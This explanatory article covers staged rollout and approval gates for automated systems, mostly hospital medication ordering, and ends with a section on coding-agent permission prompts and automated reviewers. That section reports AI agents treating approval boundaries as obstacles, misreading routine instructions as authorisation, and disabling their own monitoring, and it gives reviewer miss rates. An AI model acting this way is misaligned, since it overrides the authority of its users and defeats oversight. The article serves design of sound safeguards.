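# Staged rollout and human approval for automated systems that take consequential actions

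## What staged rollout and approval gates are

Staged rollout and human approval are two safeguards for automated systems that take actions, such as sending a prescription, placing an order or dosing a drug. Human approval means a person agrees to each action before it takes effect. Staged rollout means the people responsible for a system release it in steps, giving it more to do or watching it less closely as evidence about it accumulates. In medicine, the clearest example of both is hospital drug ordering, where a prescription already passes through several people, any of whom can stop it.

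### The path of a medication order

Suppose a doctor in a large American hospital orders an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes the steps such an order goes through. The doctor enters it in a structured computer form that offers the usual doses and frequencies. *Clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, compares the order with the patient's record and warns of an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dose too high for weak kidneys. A pharmacist then checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, and verifies the order or discusses it with the doctor. Only then can a nurse remove a routine drug from the ward's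 dispensing cabinet, which is locked and linked to the patient's record. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm that the patient, drug, dose, time and route match the order. In some hospitals the nurse also scans the infusion pump, which then takes its settings directly from the order.

An *external action* is a change that a system makes outside itself, such as sending a prescription or starting a pump. (Programmers call this a side effect, but in medicine that term means an unwanted effect of a drug.) A warning on the doctor's screen is not an external action, because nothing happens to the patient unless somebody signs. An *approval gate* is a point at which an external action waits until an authorised person accepts, changes or rejects it. Every handover in the heparin order is therefore a gate. The gates also have bypasses. Nurses can take antidotes from the cabinet before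 a pharmacist has looked, because a delay could do more harm than a wrong order.

Hospitals put gates in series because none of them catches every error, and the chance of catching an error depends on where in the series it occurs. Bates, Cullen, Laird and colleagues (1995), in *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, followed 4,031 adult admissions to two hospitals in the decade when order-entry software and bedside barcodes were only beginning to spread. They traced 56% of the errors behind preventable drug injuries to ordering and 34% to administration. Staff intercepted 48% of the ordering errors but none of the administration errors, most likely because a pharmacist and a nurse could still catch a bad order, while nobody checked the drug after the nurse gave it.

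Barcode scanning puts a gate at that last point. Its effect looks modest in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, a study of six wards in a Dutch university hospital. Observers saw at least one error in 19.5% of administrations before the hospital introduced scanning together with automated dispensing, and in 15.8% afterwards. The study had no comparison wards, so some of the fall may have other causes. Other hospitals have added gates nearer the start. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a Chinese hospital where software screens each order and returns doubtful ones to the doctor, a reviewing pharmacist separates real problems from false alarms, and the dispensing pharmacist makes a final check.

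*Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human used to do. Hospitals automated transcription first, when order-entry software ended the copying of handwritten orders. Software can also take over writing the order, which leaves the later gates in place, or it can take over approving the order. Many hospitals already automate approval through *autoverification*, in which the record system verifies an order without a pharmacist reviewing it first. The share of US hospitals that use it for at least some drugs rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*. It can cover most of a department's orders. Todd, Thompson and Russell (2020), in *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency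 department medication orders*, found that about 32,000 of more than 46,000 orders bypassed the pharmacist in a year. *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, does not allow hospitals to autoverify selected drugs as a blanket practice.

Removing the pharmacist also weakens the next gate. The bedside scan only checks that the drug matches the order, so it doesn't catch an error in the order itself.

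### Scope and supervision

A *staged rollout* releases a system in steps, each with a wider scope or less supervision than the last. *Scope* is what the system may handle, such as particular patients, drugs or tasks. One way to limit scope is with a *formulary*, the list of drugs that a system or an institution may use. The software that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot has a formulary of 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). *Supervision* is how much of the system's work people check, and when.

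| Supervision | What people do | Where an error ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running (shadow mode) | The system receives live cases and staff record its outputs, but nobody acts on them | In the records only |
| Pre-action review | A person checks every action before it takes effect | At the gate, if the reviewer notices it |
| Retrospective review | A person checks every action soon after it has taken effect | With the patient, until the reviewer notices it |
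| Sampled review | A person checks only a share of the actions, after they have taken effect | With the patient, perhaps for good |
| None | Nobody checks routinely | With the patient, until harm or a complaint brings it to light |

Under any of these arrangements, the system may hand a case to a person instead of continuing, which is called *escalation*. *Promotion* means moving a system to less supervision, and *rollback* means moving it back to more. One obvious figure to cite in favour of a promotion is the *agreement rate*, the share of the system's decisions that a human reviewer accepts.

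Pharmacists' review of drug orders shows that scope and supervision can vary even where the technology is much the same. Shermock and colleagues compare American hospitals with Helsinki University Hospital, which installed a record system from the American supplier Epic between 2018 and 2021. In the United States, pharmacists review nearly all orders before the nurse gives the drug, which is pre-action review with a wide scope. Helsinki has largely used retrospective review with a narrow scope. Its pharmacists have mostly reviewed selected orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, in some units and on weekdays, and nurses could give the drug before the pharmacist had reviewed the order. The new system has since allowed the hospital to begin checking in advance.

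Widening a system's scope while people still review each action before it is taken mostly adds to the reviewers' work, at least while they can keep up. Reducing supervision over the same patients and drugs saves reviewers time but lets through the actions they would have stopped. A hospital that makes both changes in the same week and then sees more errors will struggle to tell which change caused them.

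### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale of how work is divided between people and computers goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. Its ten levels run from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides and acts without regard to the person. Approval gates belong in the middle. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

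The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to underestimate. If the doctor is called away, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system gives the drug.

A single number also can't show how much of each part of a job is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. For the heparin order, software might collect the laboratory results and calculate a dose unaided, while a doctor still makes the choice and a nurse still starts the pump. An approval gate normally sits between choosing the action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a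 pharmacist who used to read every order may now read only those that software has flagged, which is a different and perhaps harder job.

American medicine has its own classification, and it comes from billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes with which US doctors report their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. *Assistive* software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. *Augmentative* software derives something new, such as a risk score, but offers no independent interpretation of it. *Autonomous* software reaches its own interpretation with no clinician involved at the time, and the AMA divides this class into three levels:

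- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must decide whether to implement it.
- At Level II the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action before it happens.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

These match levels 5, 6 and 7 of the older scale fairly well. The word "autonomous" can mislead, though, since a Level I system changes nothing for a patient until a clinician consents. The classes are in regular use. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 classified codes, in fields including cardiology and insulin dosing.

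The 2026 revision also tightened Level III. The earlier definition, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), specified only that a clinician who disagreed with the software had to take the initiative to contest it. The current text adds that doctors should oversee the software and review its performance, typically over many interventions, but it does not specify how often. At Level III, a doctor might read every action the same afternoon or one action in fifty at the end of the month, which would make a large difference to a patient given the wrong dose. A description of a system's level of autonomy should therefore also state how its actions will be reviewed.

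### Where staging comes from

Drug trials are medicine's version of staged rollout. *Step 3*, a US Food and Drug Administration guide to clinical research, describes four phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. Phase 2 adds safety data from up to several hundred patients, but is still too small to show whether the drug is beneficial. Phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, tests for benefit and is more likely to reveal rare side effects. Phase 4 follows several thousand people after approval. About 70% of drugs advance from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three.

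Software companies adopted staged rollout because their tests miss defects. In a *canary release*, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas, a company gives a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. *Canary Release* (2014) mentions companies that start with their own employees. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that live users are needed because a test environment is never identical to the real one and tests probably do not cover every situation. In its example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1% (0.20 × 0.05) instead of 20%. The other 95% of traffic stays on the old version and serves as a control group, so engineers can compare the two error rates and roll back if the new version is worse.

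Neither clinical trials nor canary releases are an exact precedent for a drug-ordering system. Both mainly widen scope, from a few people to many. Promoting a drug-ordering system in a hospital can also mean removing a person who has been correcting its output. Neither precedent has a real equivalent to this step, because no one approves each effect a drug has in the body, and canary software answers live requests without approval from the start. Harm from a wrong dose may also take days to appear and then look like the illness, whereas a failed web request shows up at once.

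### Evidence gathered under supervision

The central difficulty of staged autonomy is that a team that wants to relax supervision has to argue from evidence it gathered while supervision was tight. Suppose a system writes 10,000 medical orders, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and nothing else. The reviewers agree with the system 99.5% of the time, and 50 wrong orders reach patients. Without the reviewers, all 100 would reach patients, doubling the harm even though the system is no worse than before.

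Now suppose the reviewers grow tired and catch only 10 of the 100. The agreement rate rises to 99.9%. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can therefore make a system look readier for promotion just when review is failing. Silent running avoids this problem because clinicians who never see the output cannot defer to it, but nobody learns what would have happened to the patients if the orders had gone through.

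Some faults are visible only to the people whose checks would end when a system is promoted. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a clinical laboratory that was testing software to release blood results without a manual check. Staff kept checking results by hand during the trial. They had set the software's limits for electrolytes, the salts in the blood, somewhat wider than the normal range. Small disturbances, such as unstable voltage or a change in the water's conductivity, then shifted a few results slightly, and the software kept approving them. Staff found the problem in their manual review and narrowed the limits. If they had stopped checking a few weeks earlier, the errors might have continued for a long time.

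Shermock and colleagues report that before Helsinki's new record system arrived, there was talk of decision support replacing clinical pharmacists' medication reviews. After it arrived, ordering errors increased and became more visible, since staff had under-reported them before. Experienced nurses who might have caught them were scarce. Doctors and nurses ended up asking for pharmacists' checks at weekends too.

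Some of the evidence for removing a check can be gathered only after the check is removed, so waiting for complete evidence before removing any checks doesn't work. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' working group on autoverification described this as a catch-22, saying that "the evidence base cannot be built without implementation" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review). The practical solution is to reduce supervision within a limited scope. A hospital can relax review first for a short list of drugs and patients where a mistake would do little damage, and keep enough retrospective or sampled review to notice the mistakes that follow. This works only if someone has first sorted the actions by how much harm they can do and how easily staff can undo them.

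## Which actions need approval, and how an approval step works

Requiring approval for every action would overwhelm reviewers with trivial requests, so the people who run automated systems first sort actions by how much damage a mistake could do. Utah, for example, lets companies test prescribing software under state supervision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials are more reluctant to allow something the greater the possible harm and the harder it is to undo. It also matters how soon someone would notice the mistake. A patient can stop taking a wrong drug, but will keep taking it for three months if nobody checks until then.

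### Four actions compared

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Undoing it | When somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a note | None while it is a draft | Delete or correct the text | When the clinician reads it, often the same day |
| Ordering a blood test | A needless needle stick, some cost, perhaps a false alarm | Cancel before anyone draws the sample | Within hours or days |
| Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Low blood pressure, kidney damage, disturbed blood salts | Stop the drug, though some damage may remain | Often after weeks or months |
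| Starting an anticoagulant | Serious bleeding, or a clot if the dose is too low | Stop or reverse the drug, which does not repair a bleed in the brain | Sometimes only when the patient bleeds |

Drafting an entry in a patient's record needs no approval, because the draft becomes an external action only when a clinician signs it and colleagues start to rely on it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that sets conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients, places the approval step at the signature. Its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires the person who wrote each entry to take a specific step to confirm that it is accurate.

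Ordering the wrong blood test does little harm, and failing to order a needed one is often worse, so a slow approval step could do more harm than the errors it prevents. But if the software also reads the result and adjusts a dose, the test is the first step of a dosing decision, and it makes sense to base the approval requirement for the whole sequence on the dose adjustment.

Renewing a blood-pressure drug is riskier than it looks. The patient has taken the drug before without obvious trouble, and a wrong renewal looks just like a right one. When a renewal is wrong, it is usually because something has changed since the last prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists changes that a full medical record might reveal, such as new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or blood pressure that the treatment has pushed too low. Refusing a renewal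 also carries risks. The office cites an estimate that links patients' failure to take their medicines to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

Blood-pressure drugs also differ from one another, so "blood-pressure renewals" is too broad a category for a single level of supervision. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the salts in the blood, the office proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

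Starting an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting, is the clearest case for requiring approval in advance. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* explains that an effective dose of warfarin, an older anticoagulant, is so near a harmful one that patients need close monitoring with blood tests. Approval also has to be quick, because a patient with a fresh clot can't wait in a queue. In Utah's refill pilots, software may not start a drug or change a dose at all.

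### Allowed lists, exclusions and escalation triggers

An *allowed list* specifies what a system may do and blocks everything else. One example is a formulary, which in Utah's pilots ranges from roughly 20 drugs to roughly 200. A *hard exclusion* is something the system may never do, such as prescribing a controlled drug. The difference matters most for cases nobody foresaw. When a new drug reaches the market, an allowed list blocks it until somebody adds it, while a list of exclusions lets it through until somebody excludes it. Exclusions are still useful within an allowed list, for example to block a permitted drug for anyone who is pregnant.

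An *escalation trigger* sends a case to a person based on the facts of that case. The Utah office proposed several for renewing apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer anticoagulants. Before each refill, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers that increase the risk of bleeding, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. These questions catch only what patients notice and report, so the proposal adds doctors' visits and requires current laboratory results before the software releases a refill.

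Utah also requires companies to treat escalation as correct behavior by the tool, and officials write the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Without such a term, a company that advertised how many of its cases the software completes alone, as a share of the total, would have a reason to change the triggers so that fewer cases escalate.

Overcautious triggers delay treatment. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, a systematic review, cites work by Strom and colleagues on an order-entry alert meant to prevent a drug interaction. Doctors who saw the alert did not prescribe the drug, and some patients who needed it immediately did not get it in time. Overcautious triggers also send reviewers so many harmless cases that they may stop looking closely. Looser triggers send reviewers fewer cases but let through more of the dangerous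 ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off. Claude Code is the AI company's agent for writing and running software. In auto mode, a fast filter blocks any action it flags as doubtful, and a slower check then re-examines the blocked actions. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced the share of ordinary actions stopped to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

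The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The tradeoff may still be reasonable for a programmer whose files are backed up, but it would be hard to defend for decisions about anticoagulants.

An organization can also reduce the reviewers' load without loosening a trigger. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to automated approval in the company's coding agent, Codex, recommends changing what the agent may do without asking if too many mundane actions are going to review. A hospital could do the same by moving one well-understood group of orders onto the allowed list and leaving the triggers strict for everything else.

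### One order through the gate

Suppose software proposes apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, for an 81-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. It fills in the whole order but can't sign it.

It's safer to make signing technically impossible for the software than to instruct it not to sign. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic prescription application requirements* amount to a detailed design for an approval gate, although they cover only controlled drugs, such as opioids, and not apixaban. Only the practitioner named on the prescription may sign it, using two-factor authentication (two separate proofs of identity). Two people must act together to change who has permission to sign, so nobody can alone give that permission to a colleague or a program.

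The reviewer then needs to see the order, the reasons for it and the data behind it. The federal rules require the patient's full name, the drug, its strength, the quantity, the directions and any refills to stay on the screen while the practitioner signs. They do not require laboratory results or an explanation, so the practitioner knows what the prescription contains but may lack the information to judge whether it is appropriate.

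To catch a wrong dose, the doctor needs the patient's details. Doctors usually halve the dose of apixaban for this condition if the patient meets two of three criteria: being at least 80 years old, weighing 60 kg or less, and having raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. This patient meets the age criterion and weighs 58 kg, so she should get 2.5 mg. A screen that shows her age and weight beside the dose makes the error easy to spot.

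The software's explanation may help the doctor find a mistaken assumption, but a fluent explanation may also persuade the doctor to accept one. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for this reason. In the company's tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. Doctors may respond differently from software, but showing them the patient's data before the explanation would at least let them form their own view.

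The doctor can accept the order, edit it or reject it. Here the doctor changes the dose to 2.5 mg. The log should keep both versions, because an agreement rate that counts edited orders as accepted would hide a dosing error.

A rejection should also prevent the software from trying to get the same result another way. Otherwise it might reword the request or send it to other doctors until someone agreed. OpenAI instructs Codex not to seek the same outcome through a workaround after a refusal. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's work.

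Finally, the software sends exactly what the doctor approved and logs the result. The federal rules require the log to include the time, the type of event, the person involved and whether the step succeeded, and the application must prevent anyone from changing the log. Each practitioner also receives a monthly list of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name, which could expose a prescription they never signed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes also using logs to investigate security alerts, by tracing an action back through the approval decisions to the original request.

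### How the gate can fail

**The order changes after approval.** Suppose another program converts the apixaban order into the pharmacy's format and restores the default dose of 5 mg. The record then shows a doctor's approval for a dose that no doctor approved. Under the controlled-drug rules, a prescription needs another review if its key details change after the practitioner has marked it ready, and it is cancelled if they change after signature. A digital signature makes tampering detectable because it is a code computed from the contents and no longer matches if they change. Pharmacies must also not alter a prescription when they transfer it between them, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A*.

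The patient's condition can also change after approval. If a blood test an hour later suggests that the woman is bleeding, the approval is out of date. A careful design would recheck the important data just before sending the order, or make approvals expire.

An approval step should not treat silence as consent, because it would then work least well when reviewers are busiest. Under its State Operations Manual, CMS does not accept a failure to disapprove an entry within a set period as authentication. *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), the agency's latest list of changes to the manual, does not include that passage. Codex follows the same principle and does not run an action if its automatic review times out, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI also tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show the action to be unsafe.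 Hospitals need that distinction too. If nobody has looked at an urgent order, the software should pass it to another reviewer, since leaving the patient untreated may be as dangerous as treating her wrongly.

**Reviewers approve in batches.** A button that approves forty renewals at once makes it easy to miss a wrong one. The controlled-drug rules permit one signature for several prescriptions only if they are for the same patient and the practitioner has marked each one ready with its details on the screen. Ordinary renewals get less protection. The Utah office describes covering clinicians who work through queues of refill requests with little individual review of recent test results, though it acknowledges that national data on how closely they look are limited. Batches also distort the evidence for promotion, because the log may show forty approvals when the reviewer made one decision.

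**The reviewer lacks the record.** CMS does not let practitioners authenticate an entry they can't display. The problem is harder to notice when the order is on the screen but most of the patient's history is missing. A doctor reviewing a renewal in Utah's pilot may have only data from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. Those data do not reliably include laboratory results or blood pressure, and they may show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug.

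The Utah office acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the renewals treat, but it recommended against requiring a full record. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs without one, and by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office preferred that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons when patients decline.

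The comparison with ordinary practice is a reasonable argument for allowing the renewals, but a much weaker argument that a doctor's approval is good evidence of safety. A doctor who has only the information the software used will tend to miss the same things, and the two will agree for that reason.

### Approving a protocol in advance

Clinicians can approve a rule once instead of approving each action. A *standing order* lets a nurse or other authorised staff start a test or treatment when a patient meets set criteria, before a doctor has written an order for that patient. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows hospitals to use standing orders if medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them, they are consistent with evidence-based guidelines, and the same groups review them regularly. A responsible practitioner must also sign each use promptly afterwards, except for flu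 and pneumococcal vaccines.

Standing orders suit the blood test better than the anticoagulant. The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) says hospitals may use them for common tests such as urinalysis and electrocardiograms. It also warns that Medicare and other insurers may refuse to pay if no doctor has evaluated the patient or nobody has documented why the patient needed the test.

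Rules for drugs can be stricter. Ohio State University's *Order writing privileges* allows standing orders for medication only in emergencies, when waiting for a signature may be more dangerous than acting without one. CMS published a note saying that staff needed a practitioner's order before starting an approved drug protocol. CMS later withdrew the note because it might confuse hospitals about whether rapid response teams, which treat patients who suddenly get worse, could act without delay.

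Reviewing each case lets a doctor notice something unusual about the patient, but the doctor has to pay attention every time. With a protocol, several professions can examine one set of criteria carefully, away from the pressure of a busy ward. However, a mistake in the criteria affects every patient who meets them. The later signature gives only limited protection, because by the time a doctor can decline to sign for an unnecessary drug, the patient has already had it.

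In the second phase of Utah's refill pilots, AI software may send renewals straight to a pharmacist under a protocol set by doctors, and a doctor's name remains on each prescription. How useful the doctors' approval of the protocol is depends on how well they can predict what the software will do. They can work out how a rule that blocks renewal when a laboratory result is missing will affect any patient, but they can't predict an AI model's judgement in the same way. The Utah office requires fixed, rules-based limits in future proposals to let software write new prescriptions. Doctors can approve those limits in advance, but the model's choices within them still need testing.

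### Permission prompts in software agents

Coding agents take far more actions than a prescribing system does, but their developers sort those actions in much the same way. In auto mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking. It also edits files in the user's project freely, because programmers can review and undo those edits with version control. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a separate check. Most drug orders would fall into this last group, because medicine has no comparable way to undo their effects on a patient.

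OpenAI confines Codex to a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer in which the agent can work freely. By default, the agent must ask before it edits files outside its workspace or uses the network. It must also ask before taking any action that a connected tool's label marks as destructive, so the approval step depends partly on accurate labels.

Users who see frequent prompts can start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people don't read the individual requests. The figures alone don't prove it, since most commands are routine and a plan offers more to disagree with. Anthropic has stronger evidence from a controlled test, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous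 command.

Users have also weakened the approval step. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer an automated reviewer that replaces most approval prompts, and Anthropic made its version the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewer, which approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. A separate agent reviews the requests because, according to OpenAI, the main agent is trained to complete the user's task and can therefore treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

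An automated reviewer must also decide what the user has already agreed to, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes on this question. It usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

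Codex therefore limits what a user's override covers. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the retry still goes through review, and the approval does not cover similar actions later. Claude Code's automated reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To go ahead with one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

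## How well human approval catches errors

Requiring human approval for high-stakes actions protects patients only if the reviewer notices the bad ones. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, measures this. Ordinary logs don't show it, because they record missed errors as approvals. Researchers therefore give reviewers outputs with known errors and count how many they approve.

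### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients each. Each case listed three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software warned about the dangerous drug. In three others, it warned about a safe drug instead. The students knew that the remaining three cases had no alerts.

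| Alerts | Cases where students prescribed the dangerous drug | Cases where students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the software gave no warning. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, here by dropping a safe drug. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference, which they could open from the order screen.

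Students did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, but correct alerts helped so much that even mediocre software would be worth having. Students missed 8.3% of the dangerous drugs that the software flagged, 77.8% of those it didn't flag, and about 49% when they had no software. If they relied on the software to the same degree regardless of its accuracy, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with it than without it as long as it flagged more than about 41% of them (0.41 × 8.3% + 0.59 × 77.8% ≈ 49%). However, the students were not a good safeguard against the software's mistakes, since they caught only 22% of the dangerous drugs it missed.

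These were students, and no real patient could be harmed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study in which experienced doctors reading real heart tracings did better. They accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants or heart rhythm drugs.

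### Overridden drug alerts

When software flags a doctor's drug order, the doctor decides whether to override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Override rates vary so widely that a rate alone is little help in judging whether clinicians are careless. If most alerts are pointless, a careful doctor will override most of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but it examined drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts.

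Other overrides were plainly mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. In a sample of overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 68.2% were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, reviewers considered only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

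The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert are not much help in telling good overrides from bad. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but choosing that reason from a menu doesn't show that anyone did the monitoring. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more drug injuries.

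*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians get into the habit of overriding alerts after many false alarms, and so also dismiss the alert that matters. An approval gate can make approving a habit in the same way. If nearly every order in the queue is fine, approving is nearly always right, and the reviewer gets little practice at rejecting orders.

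### Physicians given flawed advice

Researchers have run similar tests with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

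Physicians who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received three flawed recommendations out of six. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since the other three recommendations were sound, the loss on the flawed ones was probably nearer 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may have avoided the errors by not reading them. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

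*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, first alone and then with AI help. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers.

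In the same experiment, when physicians began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they caught the error and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, a list of references beside a proposed order could easily make reviewers less careful.

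### Physicians overseeing AMIE

Unlike those two trials, Google's study of AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, had an approval gate (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviewed patient actors by text message, but the researchers barred it from giving them individual medical advice. It then wrote a structured note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician with more than five years' experience read the note alongside the full transcript, edited whatever seemed wrong, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and drafting. The overseeing physicians didn't know whose work they were reading.

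The overseers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios, but that rate alone makes the oversight look much better than a separate panel of physicians judged it to be. The panel endorsed the overseer's decision in only half of the cases. It judged that the overseer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% and had lacked enough information to decide in another 6.7%.

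The overseers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in 6.7% of scenarios and worse in 21.7%. When the draft came from an early-career physician, edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios. Part of this difference could be regression to the mean, since AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. The overseers also had no special training, and the software gave them few ways to respond. They did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up, which a reader can check against the transcript.

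It is therefore hard to tell whether oversight made the system safer. A physician who slightly weakens ten good diagnoses and removes one invented allergy lowers the average score, but may have prevented the only serious injury. A hospital needs to count severe errors separately to judge an approval gate.

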